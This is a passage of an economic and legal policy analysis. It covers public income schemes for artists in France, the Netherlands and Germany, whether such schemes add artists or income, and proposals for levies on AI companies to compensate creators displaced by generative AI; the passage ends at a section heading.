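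France, the Netherlands and Germany have each supported artists for long enough to provide some evidence on how such support affects the number of people working in the arts. All three began before generative AI existed, and none has funded the support with a tax on AI.

### The argument that subsidies add artists instead of income

Hans Abbing, a Dutch economist and visual artist, made the best-known version of the argument in *Why Are Artists Poor?* (2002). Many people want to be artists so much that they accept low pay, and many overestimate their chances of success. When the state makes artists' lives a little easier, Abbing argues, more people enter the arts and fewer leave, so the country ends up with more artists, who are just as poor as before.

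A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose people join the arts when they expect to be better off there than in another job, and leave when they expect to be worse off. The number of artists then settles where

R/N + S + J = W

R is what customers pay artists in a year, N is the number of artists, and S is a yearly payment from the state to each of them. J is the value, in money, that an artist puts on doing work she enjoys, and W is the pay she could get elsewhere.

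If R is €100 million, J is €10,000 and W is €30,000, the market supports 5,000 artists earning €20,000 each without a state payment. If the state pays every artist €5,000 a year, newcomers keep arriving until there are 6,667 artists. Each then earns €15,000 from customers and still has €20,000 in total.

The model also shows why displaced workers need help even if Abbing is right. Suppose AI cuts R to €70 million. At first, 5,000 artists share it and earn €14,000 each. In the long run, 1,500 of them leave, and the 3,500 who stay earn €20,000 again. But leaving can take years for someone who has only ever worked as an illustrator.

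The result depends on the assumptions that money affects people's choice of career, that customers don't spend more because there are more artists, and that newcomers can get the payment. If a scheme pays only existing artists, a school leaver who becomes one won't receive anything from it.

The French sociologist Pierre-Michel Menger puts more of the blame on how employers hire. In *Artistic Labor Markets and Careers* (1999), he described employment and unemployment in the arts rising at the same time. Theatres and film producers hire for one project at a time and like to have many people to choose from. In France, unemployment insurance supports those people between projects, so employers do not have to. The number of workers can then grow faster than the amount of work, leaving less for each worker.

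### France's unemployment insurance for performers and technicians

France has a special unemployment insurance scheme for *intermittents du spectacle*, the performers and technicians who work on short contracts in theatre, music, film and television. In an older comparison in its report *La gestion du régime d'indemnisation des intermittents du spectacle*, the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, found no close equivalent in neighbouring countries. Spain and Belgium had only slightly adjusted their ordinary rules, and Germany and Italy had rules for seasonal or irregular workers that were not reserved for the arts.

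To qualify for benefits, a worker needs 507 hours of work within twelve months. A performer who earns a fee per show can count 12 hours for each, so 43 shows are enough. She can then draw benefits until an anniversary date, at most a year later, when officials check whether she has worked another 507 hours.

Unédic (2018), the body that manages French unemployment insurance, gives the formula that has applied since 2016. For performers with ordinary pay and hours it is

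daily benefit = B × (0.36 × P/5,000 + 0.26 × H/507 + 0.70)

A performer's daily benefit depends on her pay and hours over the qualifying period, plus a fixed part that is the same for everyone, equal to 0.70 times a base amount of €31.36. Pay above €13,700 and hours above 690 count for much less. An actor who earned €10,000 for 507 hours gets about €53 a day before deductions. If he had earned €20,000 for the same hours, he would get about €63, only a fifth more, partly because the fixed part stays the same. The scheme is therefore partly insurance and partly a basic income for people who keep working in the performing arts.

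He gets the benefit only for days without work, but the conversion from hours to days is generous. If he works 40 hours in a month, he loses about five days of benefit and collects the other 25, or roughly €1,320, on top of his wages. In an average month of 2024, 82% of recipients did some work, according to Unédic's *Allocataires après un CDD d'intermittent du spectacle* (2026). Those who drew benefits received an average of €1,150 a month after deductions, compared with €1,040 for unemployment benefit recipients in general.

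Employers throughout the private sector help pay for the scheme through their unemployment contributions. A general tax on incomes has replaced the contributions that most employees used to pay, but intermittents still pay one. Contribution rates are higher in the performing arts, but the sector pays in far less than its workers receive. Benefits cost €1.37 billion in 2018, up from €1.30 billion the year before, according to Pôle emploi, the French employment agency at the time. The 2024 averages imply about €1.7 billion a year. Intermittents earned €3.0 billion in wages in 2023, according to the agency's successor, France Travail (2025). Workers in the sector therefore get more than one euro in benefits for every two they earn in wages.

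Ending the scheme would save less than it costs, because many of its members would claim ordinary unemployment benefit instead.

Roughly 40,000 people drew the benefit in the early 1990s and roughly 100,000 a decade later. The scheme had 138,000 recipients at the end of 2024, though the counting method has changed. Abbing and Menger would expect this growth, but the figures do not prove that the benefit caused it. France also gained private television channels and many festivals over the period, and some employers replaced permanent staff with people on short contracts, who joined the scheme without being new to the arts.

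Changes in the rules are a better test than the long trend. In 2003 France shortened the period in which people had to work 507 hours to qualify for benefits from twelve months to about ten, and strikes against the reform led to the cancellation of that summer's Avignon theatre festival. The 2016 reform restored the twelve months. Spending on benefits then rose by 0.2% in 2017, according to Pôle emploi, and by 5.5% in 2018, partly because more people received them. A longer period immediately admits people who were already working 450 hours in ten months, so even this increase is weak evidence of how many people chose a new career. The number of people working in the sector fell from 312,000 in 2023 to 305,000 in 2024, although France Travail counted more employers.

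Menger's point about thinly spread work fits the figures better. The 312,000 people who worked as intermittents in 2023 shared 129 million hours, an average of 413 each, which is below the 507 they need for the benefit. The average includes many people who worked only once or twice, but it also shows how much competition there is for hours.

### Who benefits from the short contracts

Some employers use the French scheme to subsidise staff they need all year. Suppose a television company needs an editor every week. It can hire her on short contracts for 12 days a month at €200 a day, and under the technicians' version of the formula she would also get about €960 a month in benefits. She has a reasonable income, and the company pays her less than it would have to without the benefits. French critics call workers in this position *permittents*, a blend of "permanent" and "intermittent".

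The state could make such companies hire permanent staff, but it would have to distinguish them from companies whose work is intermittent. It could also charge employers higher contributions when they repeatedly rehire the same person. Either measure would address the problem Menger describes without cutting anyone's benefit.

Much of the argument is about how many hours intermittents must work to qualify for benefits. *Intermittence pour toustes* (2026), a statement by the trade union SUD Culture, says that the employers' federation MEDEF wants to raise the threshold by 50 hours to 557. The union wants to lower it to 419, which it describes as the average number of hours that intermittents work. The official figures imply a similar average of 413. If the threshold rose to 557, people with the least work would be the first to lose their benefits.

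AI could push workers below the threshold even if the rules don't change. The scheme covers animators, graphic artists and visual effects workers, and image and video generators can do some of their work. An animator whose work falls from 600 hours a year to 450 loses a quarter of her wages and then, at her next anniversary date, her benefit as well. Experienced workers can get a short grace period, but after that they too lose the insurance when they need it most. The scheme excludes self-employed illustrators and translators because it covers only people with employment contracts.

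### The Dutch schemes of 1999 to 2012

The Netherlands' *Wet inkomensvoorziening kunstenaars* (WIK) of 1999 let artists with very low incomes take a special benefit instead of ordinary welfare for at most 48 months, spread over up to ten years. The benefit was about 70% of the welfare rate, but artists did not have to apply for other jobs, and they could earn money until their total income reached 125% of the welfare rate.

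In 2005 the government replaced it with the *Wet werk en inkomen kunstenaars* (WWIK), which kept those terms but required artists to earn a minimum amount to keep the benefit. The minimum was €2,800 after the first year, rising to €6,000 after the third, and earnings from any job counted, including a partner's. An organisation called Kunstenaars&CO checked at least once a year that recipients were still professional artists.

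*Evaluatie van de Wet werk en inkomen kunstenaars (Wwik)* (IJdens, de Laat-van Amelsfoort and Quanjel, 2010) evaluated the second scheme for the Dutch social affairs ministry, using welfare records and a telephone survey of nearly 600 artists. Its main finding was a large fall in the share of artists who were on ordinary welfare the year after leaving the scheme.

| Age | Left the WIK in 2003 | Left the WWIK in 2007 |
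|---|---|---|
| Twenties | 8% | 1% |
| Thirties | 17% | 5% |
| Forties | 29% | 11% |
| Fifty and over | 44% | 22% |
| All ages | 22% | 6% |

Part of this fall came from a shift toward younger recipients. The share of new recipients under 30 rose from 41% in 1999 to 69% in 2008 because more of them were recent graduates. If the artists who left in 2007 had gone on to welfare at the old rates for their ages, about 17% would have done so. The shift in age therefore explains about 5 of the 16 points. The earnings condition may explain some of the rest, but the economy also improved between the two measurements, and there was no control group.

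More than 70% of the artists surveyed thought the earnings condition encouraged them to become independent. But the test used income after professional expenses, so a sculptor who bought a kiln to expand her business could fall below the minimum and lose the benefit. More than a fifth of artists, most of them older, said they could not easily meet the condition.

The evaluation gives mixed evidence on Abbing's argument. New entries to the benefit fell from 1,428 in 2000 to 929 in 2007, so an open scheme with a time limit did not attract ever more people. The yearly number of recipients also fell, from about 5,250 in 2001 to 3,690 in 2008, and departures peaked in 2003 and 2004 as the first recipients used up their 48 months. However, only one in a hundred gave up art for good after leaving the benefit, so former recipients could still be in the market. About half could live entirely from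 work in their own field, and another quarter got by with the help of related or unrelated jobs. These results are a success for someone who values artists' careers, but Abbing could object that the scheme kept thousands of people competing for the same work.

The government abolished the WWIK on 1 January 2012 despite the good evaluation. It gave its reasons in *Intrekking van de Wet werk en inkomen kunstenaars* (2011), published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Ministers wrote that the question was whether the scheme was necessary, not whether it worked. They argued that graduates in other subjects also struggle to find work in their field, and the welfare office expects them to take the shortest route to any job. Ministers thought the special value of art was too weak a reason to treat artists differently, and they wanted to reduce the state's involvement in culture.

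This objection was outside the scope of the evaluation, because the ministry had not asked whether the scheme should exist. Supporters of a scheme that compensates people for displacement could justify paying artists on that ground, but they would then have to explain why it excluded displaced call-centre workers.

Saving money was a secondary aim. The government expected to save €31 million a year in benefits and administration. It assumed that 65% of the 2,300 recipients would move to ordinary welfare at €14,000 each, which would cost €21 million and leave a net saving of €10 million. It also allowed for municipalities to spend an extra €2.2 million a year on administration. In the upper house, the Eerste Kamer, a Labour senator cited calculations by the municipalities that abolition would cost money overall. On the government's figures for benefits and numbers, that would have happened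 only if about nine in ten recipients had moved to welfare, or if those who moved had stayed on it much longer than they would have stayed in the scheme. Such long stays were realistic for older artists because ordinary welfare had no time limit.

Ministers gave existing recipients no transition period. A court ordered them to provide one, which cost taxpayers about €2 million, according to *Motie van het lid Van der Ham c.s.* (2012).

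### Germany's insurance fund and the firms that pay for it

Germany's Künstlersozialkasse gives artists a smaller but longer-lasting subsidy than the schemes in the other two countries. In 2027 the levy, the federal grant and savings from earlier years should provide about €712 million for some 183,000 people, or roughly €3,900 each. Artists can stay in the scheme for their whole careers if they earn a minimum amount from self-employed creative work each year.

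If Abbing is right, this should have increased the number of people working in the arts. The fund insured 30,295 people at the end of 1987 and now insures more than 180,000, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. They are still poorly paid. Olaf Zimmermann of the German Cultural Council told parliament that they reported an average income of €21,016 a year at the start of 2025. *Stellungnahme Olaf Zimmermann* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives the figures by occupation.

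But the subsidy cannot explain the changes of the past decade, since its terms were the same for all members. Between 2015 and 2025 the number of insured writers and journalists fell from 43,271 to 37,405, while the number of insured performers rose from 24,400 to 32,176. Zimmermann sees the rise in performers as a sign that some who once had jobs now work freelance. Total membership has been falling since 2022. The market for each kind of work seems to affect membership more than a subsidy of €3,900 does.

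The fund's larger problem is its income from firms. The Bundesregierung's *Künstlersozialabgabe-Verordnung 2027* (2026), a draft from June 2026, would raise the levy from 4.9% to 5.0% for 2027, the same rate as in 1987. The rate is that low only because the fund would spend its entire remaining surplus in 2027. Without the surplus, the rate would have to be 5.9%, according to *Berechnung des Künstlersozialabgabesatzes 2027* (2026), the calculation behind the draft.

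Firms are also paying artists less. They reported €7.58 billion in fees for 2024, and the fees they had reported for 2025 by the end of March 2026 were 5.35% lower than those reported for 2024 at the same stage a year earlier. The ministry assumes that fees will rise again by 0.5% in 2026 and 0.9% in 2027. The BBK, the national association of visual artists, questions this forecast in its *Stellungnahme zur Künstlersozialabgabe-Verordnung 2027* because governments are cutting culture budgets and the market is weak. If fees instead fell by another 5.35% in both 2026 and 2027, they would come to about €6.4 billion, and covering the same need without a surplus would take a levy rate of 6.7%.

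Nobody has shown how much of the fall is due to AI. Zimmermann reports that, according to a survey by the council's working groups, many of the routine jobs that pay artists' bills are disappearing. Clients who generate this work with software owe no levy on it, but the artists they no longer hire are still members of the fund.

The fund's costs would fall too, because members' pension and health contributions depend on what they earn. If every member's income and the fees firms pay both fell by a tenth, the levy rate would hardly need to change. The illustrators would bear the loss through smaller pensions. For now, though, costs are rising relative to fees. The ministry expects members' incomes to rise by 2% in 2026 and 2.5% in 2027, after a year in which fees appear to have fallen by more than 5%. The levy also applies to fees paid to artists the fund doesn't insure, so those artists may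 have lost more work than its members.

The concert promoters' association BDKV (2026) describes a vicious circle in which fewer productions bring in less levy, and firms that still produce then face higher costs. A higher levy rate would also make human work more expensive compared with AI software, on which no levy is due. This second effect is probably small, because raising the levy from 5% to 6% adds €10 to the price of a €1,000 illustration, and a client who can generate an acceptable picture for almost nothing already has a much stronger reason to switch.

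The levy's legal basis might weaken before its finances fail. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted the levy in 1987 partly because 5% was a modest burden. The parliamentary researchers think the court could rule differently if far fewer firms paid and the state made up the shortfall by setting a disproportionate rate. In January 2026, they saw no sign of this happening. The governing parties have promised to extend the levy to the digital use of artists' work, and the BBK wants large online platforms to pay it.

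### What the extra artists are worth

If lasting support does raise the number of artists, whether the money is wasted depends on what those artists would otherwise have done, who they are and what they make.

Support helps artists stay in the field. In Ireland, recipients were less likely than the control group to stop working in the arts, and in the Dutch survey almost nobody quit. This is valuable if an artist's work has dropped off temporarily, because by leaving she may lose skills and contacts that took ten years to build. If AI has ended the demand for what she does, support may only delay a change of career that gets harder with age. Zimmermann, who argues for artists' interests, expects the number who can live from creative work to fall considerably and asks for state-funded retraining.

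Support may also change who can become an artist. Without it, only people with wealthy parents or a well-paid partner can get through ten years of low earnings, and in Abbing's model they would make up much of the profession. Payments could let in poorer people with more talent. The Dutch scheme was open only to people with very low incomes, and 8% of the recipients surveyed had come from ordinary welfare. But the benefit was below the welfare rate and hard to live on without other money, so it may have helped graduates with family support the most. IJdens and colleagues break recipients down by age, sex, art form and city, but not by parents' income. There is less evidence for better access than for the other claims made for lasting support.

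The case that support produces more culture is stronger, though the gain is hard to measure. Irish recipients finished more work, and French theatres and festivals can hire from a large pool of trained people at short notice. Menger's own research also supports having many artists, because nobody can reliably predict who will succeed, and a country that lets more people try should find more of the good ones.

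Mazzucato (2025), in *The Public Value of Arts and Culture*, argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues the arts because it misses their effect on how people imagine the future. She also cites an estimate that each £1 generated by arts and culture in England leads to another £1.23 elsewhere in the economy. Such multipliers describe how money from existing activity spreads to suppliers, hotels and shops, but they do not show what one more subsidised painter adds. Money spent on building houses or hiring nurses also spreads through the economy.

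### A permanent payment that does not draw people in

A payment for displaced workers needs to help people who chose the work before AI took part of it away. Unlike the European schemes, it does not need to make the arts attractive, so the entry effect is easier to avoid.

The simplest safeguard is to pay only people with a record of creative earnings before a fixed date, ideally before the scheme is announced. A school leaver then can't qualify for the payment by becoming an illustrator, so S drops out of a newcomer's decision in the model.

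The scheme must also keep paying people who leave the arts. Ireland requires recipients to prove every year that they still have an active practice, and the Dutch scheme had a similar rule. If displaced illustrators had to keep illustrating to receive €5,000 a year, the model in which AI cut spending to €70 million would have 4,667 artists instead of 3,500. People would stay for the payment and push down each other's fees. If they kept the payment when they moved to another job or a course, they would have the same reasons to stay or leave as without it.

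A fixed date cannot work forever, because AI will displace some people who start their careers after it. A permanent scheme would need a rolling test, such as a certain level of earnings from the same occupation in three of the previous six years. This brings back some of the entry effect, but newcomers would first have to find paying customers, which is hard in a shrinking market. The French rule is also a rolling test, but it looks back only twelve months, so a worker whose hours collapse soon stops qualifying. A displacement scheme should base its test on the years before a worker's income fell, and could then pay a share of the lost income instead of topping up current earnings.

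Time limits on payments weaken the incentive to choose a career in the arts. If the state paid €5,000 a year for four years of a forty-year career, the payments would average €500 a year over the career, and the number of artists in the first version of the model would rise by about 130 instead of 1,667. Young people may give more weight to the early years than this average does, especially if the money comes just after they graduate, as it did for most new recipients in the Netherlands.

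A single time limit would treat older workers badly. After the Dutch benefit ended, 1% of people in their twenties were on welfare, compared with 22% of those aged fifty and over. The state could set longer limits for people with longer records, since a 55-year-old translator has less time to learn another trade and couldn't have known about generative AI when she chose hers. Copying the Dutch condition that earnings must rise each year would be risky unless income from outside the arts also counted, because the scheme would otherwise drop the people whose market had disappeared.

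These rules would give nothing to graduates who cannot get a first commission because of AI. Extending the payment to them would reopen it to anyone who wants to be an artist. A government could instead offer them a limited number of starting grants from its culture budget, accepting that some of the money would fund an increase in the number of artists.

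## Levies on AI companies for the use of creative works

A levy could make AI companies pay for the works they train on without tracing what each model learned from each creator. European countries already use levies for music and films that people copy at home.

### The private copying levy

EU law lets member states permit copying for private use, such as recording a film from television or moving an album to a phone, if the rights holders get "fair compensation". Nobody could collect a fee for every copy, so most member states charge the companies that make or import phones, computers, blank discs and similar products. The companies add the charge to the price, so someone who buys a phone in Germany pays a few euros for copying even if she never copies a song.

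In Germany, manufacturers' associations negotiate the rates with collecting societies, which collect fees for authors, performers and other rights holders. If the talks fail, an arbitration board and then the courts can settle the rate. In France, a commission sets the rates, with half the seats for rights holders and a quarter each for manufacturers and consumers. Both countries use surveys of how much people copy on each type of device.

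The collecting societies then share out the money. They can't know which songs each person copied, so they estimate copying from data such as sales and broadcasts. For music, French law gives half to songwriters and composers, a quarter to performers and a quarter to producers.

Part of the money can support culture more broadly. French law reserves 25% for purposes such as festivals and artists' training. Austria gave half to social and cultural institutions, and Amazon objected to this when an Austrian collecting society sued it over unpaid levies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that a state may pay part of the compensation through such institutions if they actually benefit the people entitled to it and do not discriminate, for example by excluding foreigners. Under that ruling, a government could probably use some of the levy for a guaranteed income for musicians and authors,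 but not for general welfare payments.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice raised the question again when it asked the EU court about spending that might benefit people with no claim of their own. The advocate general, who advises the EU court, argued that copyright exists mainly to get authors and performers paid but should also contribute to cultural development.

Authors and publishers have fought over such money too. In 2015 the EU court ruled against a Belgian scheme that gave publishers half the revenue from a similar levy on photocopying, because the publishers did not have to pass any benefit on to authors. EU lawmakers later allowed states to give publishers a share.

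An album copied at home competes with sales of the same album, whereas an AI picture usually competes with illustrators in general, including those whose work the AI company never copied. The private copying levy compensates only for harm from copying. In 2010 the EU court rejected a Spanish levy that also charged businesses for equipment they plainly did not use for private copying. A charge that compensates people for competition from AI would therefore need a new law.

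### What AI companies would pay, and to whom

In March 2026, Mistral's Arthur Mensch proposed a levy under which every company selling AI models in Europe, wherever it is based, would pay a share of its revenue into a European culture fund. In return, according to a policy paper by Mistral AI, nobody could sue the companies for training on material accessible on the web. The companies could still buy licences for other uses.

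The policy paper gives no rate. Mistral's head of external affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, told the news agency AFP that the company suggested 1% to 1.5%. *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture* (Torregano, 2026) put the rate at 3% to 5%, and Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) mentions a report of 1% to 5% that Mistral did not confirm. The lowest range is the most reliable because it comes from a named Mistral official.

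The legal protection in Mistral's proposal could be worth more to AI companies than the 1% levy would cost them. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about €1.3 billion, to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. A company with €10 billion of annual European revenue would take thirteen years to pay that much through the levy. A month before the proposal, the French news site Mediapart reported that Mistral had trained a model on copyrighted books, including "Harry Potter". Mistral says it respects authors' opt-outs and that popular works are hard to exclude because so many copies exist online. Its policy paper does not make clear whether the protection would cover pirated copies, which are also accessible on the web.

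*Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), by the think tank Open Future, proposes a more detailed scheme. Companies would pay a percentage of what they earn in the EU by selling access to models trained on publicly available content. Most of the money would go to creators and other rights holders through collecting societies. Authors and performers would be guaranteed a share that they could not sign away, so a publisher could not demand it as a condition of a contract. A fixed part of the money would go to libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Open Future consulted the AI company Mistral, among others, but says the proposal is its own.

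In exchange, creators would lose their current right to opt out. Under current EU rules, companies may copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) unless the rights holder has opted out. Under Open Future's scheme, people could keep their work out of training only by putting it behind a paywall or a similar barrier. An illustrator who shows her portfolio on an open website to attract clients would have to hide it or let companies train on it.

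Josef Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, proposes charging commercial AI providers and operators and paying authors whether or not AI companies had used their work. Copyright stops a competitor from copying a newspaper article, but not from publishing a different article that readers choose instead. The Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI* explains that Drexl sees this substitution as the main harm from generative AI. Collecting societies would pay authors a surcharge on what they had received from the societies over the previous five years. Kreutzer's *GenKI Position Paper on Remuneration* also argues for a compensation system separate from copyright.

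The surcharge would be cheap to run, but it would pay the most to people who already do well. At 5%, a composer who had received €20,000 from a collecting society over five years would get €1,000, and an illustrator who had received €400 would get €20. A copywriter who had never received such payments would get nothing. Drexl's levy would therefore miss many displaced workers, although in principle it would cover displacement.

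For journalism, Drexl proposes a separate levy on citizens rather than AI companies, similar to the fee German households pay for public broadcasting. Each year voters would choose which press publishers receive the money. Publishers would have to meet quality standards and spend a minimum share of their costs on journalists' pay, which would make it less attractive to replace journalists with AI. The idea is not new, but nobody has tried to implement it, according to heise online's *Legal scholars*.

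In *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (Senftleben, 2026), the Amsterdam law professor Martin Senftleben proposes that AI providers pay for generated text, pictures and music that copyright would protect if a person had made them. A company that trained its model in the United States or China may not have broken European law, but it would still owe the charge on output it delivers to users in Europe. Deciding which outputs count would be difficult, because the same chatbot may write both poems and tax letters. Somebody would have to sort billions of answers or estimate the proportions from a sample.

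The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone have also called for a levy on AI companies' revenue to support creative work. In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let Indian developers train on any lawfully obtained work without the owner's permission. Developers would owe a share of their revenue once they sold the resulting product. A committee appointed by the government would set the rate, and one organisation would collect the money for all rights holders. Nasscom, which represents India's technology companies, dissented and preferred an exception that lets companies train without paying unless owners opt out.

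### What the European Parliament voted for

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). Press reports have linked it to a charge of 5% to 7% of AI companies' turnover, but the adopted text contains no such rate.

Axel Voss, the German MEP in charge of the file, called for an immediate flat fee of 5% to 7% of global turnover until permanent rules exist. He made the proposal in an explanatory statement attached to the committee's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2026), which was not part of the resolution. Open Future objected in *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* that Voss does not specify whose revenue he would charge or which activity it must come from. If a company has a turnover of €300 billion, of which €10 billion comes from AI, a 5% fee on total turnover would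 be €15 billion, more than its AI revenue. The same fee on AI revenue alone would be €500 million.

The resolution opposes any system that gives AI companies a "global licence" to train their models in exchange for a flat-rate payment. Mistral's and India's proposals are both close to this. The Parliament prefers voluntary licences, which rights holders could negotiate individually or with others in their sector, and wants them to remain free to refuse. It also asks the European Commission to look for a way to compensate rights holders for past uses of their works. The resolution is not binding, because only the Commission can formally propose an EU law.

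The Commission has not yet decided what to propose. In May 2026 it asked for views on "targeted" legislation, which it might propose in 2027 (Preiss, 2026, *EU moves toward AI-copyright overhaul as creators, tech groups clash*). It then consulted on AI training and three other copyright questions until 3 November (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*).

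On the same day, an adviser to the EU court weakened the legal case for making AI companies pay. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) considered a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. He thought the questions about training were hypothetical in this case but analysed them anyway. In his view, training involves copying, but the exception for text and data mining neither conflicts with the normal use of works nor unreasonably harms rights holders. If the judges agree, companies could train on any lawfully accessible work whose owner has not opted out, and would have less reason to accept a levy in return for legal certainty.

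Politicians outside the EU institutions are arguing for the opposite approach. *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (Jensen, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, recommends that member states make clear the exception does not cover AI training. It also proposes "final offer" arbitration, in which each side names a price and the arbitrator must choose one. A small publisher could use this when an AI company refuses to negotiate.

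### The dispute between licences and levies

Authors' societies tend to favour collective payment. Torregano reports that Sacem, the French society of songwriters, composers and music publishers, cautiously welcomed Mistral's idea. Sacem Luxembourg calls collective management an efficient and balanced way to license works for AI. These societies have an interest in the outcome, since they would handle the money.

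Producers responded to Mistral by calling for voluntary licences. A film studio or record label with a large, valuable catalogue can expect to earn more by negotiating than from a share of a common fund, and it can refuse to license its works. The price of a licence can also reflect the value of the work, whereas a flat levy costs a company the same whether it trains on a famous film or a million obscure blog posts.

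Individual creators have much less to gain from such a market. Suppose a company would pay €5 a year to use an illustrator's pictures, but negotiating each contract takes €200 of staff time. The two sides will not make a deal, even though they would agree on the price. For this reason, Senftleben and Open Future expect AI companies to buy licences mainly from the largest rights holders. Small AI developers would also lose out because they could not afford many such deals.

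Even when a publisher sells a licence, its authors may get nothing. Senftleben points out that an author who sold all rights for a single fee usually has no contractual claim to a share. A publisher might also call the sale a "data supply contract" and argue that it owes authors a share only of licence income. Authors have some legal rights to fair pay but rarely enforce them because they fear publishers and producers will stop hiring them.

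Elena Izyumenko, also a law professor in Amsterdam, makes a similar point about human rights arguments. The UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights protects a person's interests in works "of which [she or] he is the author" (quoted in Rijo, 2026), and a record label that bought the rights to a song is not its author. Geiger (2025) also draws on human rights to argue that authors should get fair pay when companies use their work commercially.

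ITPro complained that Mistral's proposed fund would not pay individual creators for their work. The same objection applies to any levy that pays institutions, because a translator gets no benefit from a grant to an opera house. Open Future's scheme would at least pay authors, because it guarantees them a share that they cannot sign away.

Translators have particular reasons to want such a guarantee. The Authors' Rights Initiative, a German alliance of creators' organisations, says that correcting machine output at reduced rates is replacing their profession. It adds that translators cannot opt out of AI training themselves because publishers control the rights.

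AI companies are divided. Mistral would pay a levy to end the opt-out system, which it considers a handicap for European developers. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a reasonable compromise. Biga argues that easier access to data always means smaller payments to its owners, so governments must decide how much economic growth to give up to strengthen creators' position. Although creators would still have copyright against AI outputs that reproduce their works, Drexl would answer that most displacement does not involve reproduction. In *Copyright & AI*, written for a technology industry site, Wham (2026) warns that badly designed opt-out rules would make AI development more expensive, but a levy could replace those rules.

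The economist Joshua Gans proposes letting companies train on anything without a levy or licence. Creators whose losses exceeded a threshold could then claim the profit they would have made without AI. Brinsa (2026) objects in *Involuntary Credit* that a novelist would need an expert to prove such a loss and might have no money left to pay one. An illustrator whose fees have fallen by £2,750 a year could easily spend more than that on the evidence. Drexl's flat surcharge avoids this problem.

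### How many artists a levy could support

A 1% levy raises €100 million for every €10 billion of revenue. At the €16,900 a year that Ireland pays each artist in its scheme, this would support about 5,900 people for a year, before administrative costs. The table shows how that number changes with the levy rate and compares it with the roughly 8 million people who work in the EU's cultural and creative sector, according to the European Parliament.

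| Levy on €10 billion | Revenue per year | Payments of €16,900 | Share of the sector's workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €100 million | 5,900 | 0.07% |
| 1.5% | €150 million | 8,900 | 0.11% |
| 5% | €500 million | 29,600 | 0.37% |
| 7% | €700 million | 41,400 | 0.52% |

The €10 billion is a round figure, and the number of payments rises in proportion to revenue. But even at €100 billion, a 1% levy would fund payments to fewer than one worker in a hundred. The 8 million workers include accountants and ticket sellers as well as creative workers, and roughly a third of European cultural workers are self-employed. The 5,900 payments would reach about one in 450 of the self-employed.

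A levy would have to raise €2.8 billion a year to match Ireland's scheme across the EU. Ireland pays 2,000 artists in a population of about 5.4 million, and the same proportion of the EU's 450 million people would be about 167,000 artists. Raising €2.8 billion would take a levy of 28% on a base of €10 billion, or 1% on a base of €280 billion.

A levy at Mistral's rate could also pay smaller amounts to more people. If one in ten of the sector's workers were displaced and shared €100 million equally, each would get €125 a year, which would make little difference to someone who had lost half her clients. By comparison, Germany's levy on artists' fees alone is due to raise €365 million in 2027.

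A 1% levy could therefore fund a useful programme of grants, or several pilots like Ireland's, but not a guaranteed income for displaced creative workers in general. A much higher rate could pay for more, but it might raise prices or reduce investment in AI.

### Whether a levy would lead to new work

Another reason for a levy is to keep people making the works that AI learns from. Suppose a writer needs €5,000 to research a guide to a region's hiking routes and expects to earn €6,000 from it. If AI answers based on guides like hers take a third of her readers, she can expect only €4,000 and does not write it. Hikers go without the guide, and AI systems eventually give them outdated advice. Each AI company might benefit from the guide, but none has much reason to pay for it if competitors can use it for free.

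A levy solves this problem by making all the companies contribute. The writer would need at least another €1,000 to make the guide worth writing, and the payment would have to depend on her writing it. Money for guides she published ten years ago would not change her decision unless she expected the new one to earn similar payments. In the same journal issue as Senftleben's article, the economist Christian Peukert argues that the copyright debate should be about securing a continuous flow of new, high-quality works, not only about the use of existing ones.

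There is some evidence that AI reduces the supply of human work. Goldberg and Lam studied a stock-image marketplace that many human artists left after it began allowing AI images. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) reports that website owners are also blocking AI companies, and that the most valuable content is the most likely to be held back. Tumadóttir leads Creative Commons, which publishes free licences for sharing works. Its *Key Issues* (2026) calls for a levy that would fund open information in general but not give each author a right to payment.

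However, a smaller supply of human work does not always harm the public. Total sales in the stock-image marketplace rose, so customers seem to have found plenty of pictures they wanted. A levy that paid photographers to take more pictures of tennis balls would mainly benefit the photographers.

Drexl and Senftleben add that AI depends on new human work. Drexl warns that models trained too heavily on AI-generated data make more mistakes and can eventually collapse. Researchers have produced this effect in experiments by training each model almost entirely on the output of the one before. Developers can avoid it by keeping the older human data in the training set, and AI models have continued to improve as AI text has spread online. Senftleben makes the narrower and more convincing claim that AI systems need new human work to keep up with current events and new forms of expression. For example,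 a model cannot learn what a town council decided last night unless somebody attended the meeting or published a record of it.

Pearce (2026), in *The idiot's case for taxing AI to subsidize human journalists and scientists*, argues that AI companies take the results of knowledge work without paying and often without credit, which gives people less reason to do more of it. Pearce wants the United States to tax AI use, for example with a levy on tokens or data centres' energy, and to spend the money on tax credits and other subsidies for employing people in the fields that AI disrupts. Pearce keeps the plan simple because AI changes faster than lawmakers can settle detailed questions about copyright.

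Pearce would subsidise jobs because publishers and journalists have different interests. A publisher that sells its archive to an AI company can spend the money on software that replaces reporters, but it would get an employment credit only for the people it employs.

Much of the money spent on subsidising jobs would support jobs that were never at risk. Suppose a newspaper has 100 reporters and plans to dismiss ten. A credit of €10,000 for each reporter costs €1 million, and if it saves all ten jobs, the cost is €100,000 per job saved. The government could pay only for reporters above a threshold such as 90% of last year's staff, but new publications would need a different rule. The subsidy would also not help freelancers, who do much of the work that AI displaces.

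### Whether a fund or a licence rewards new work better

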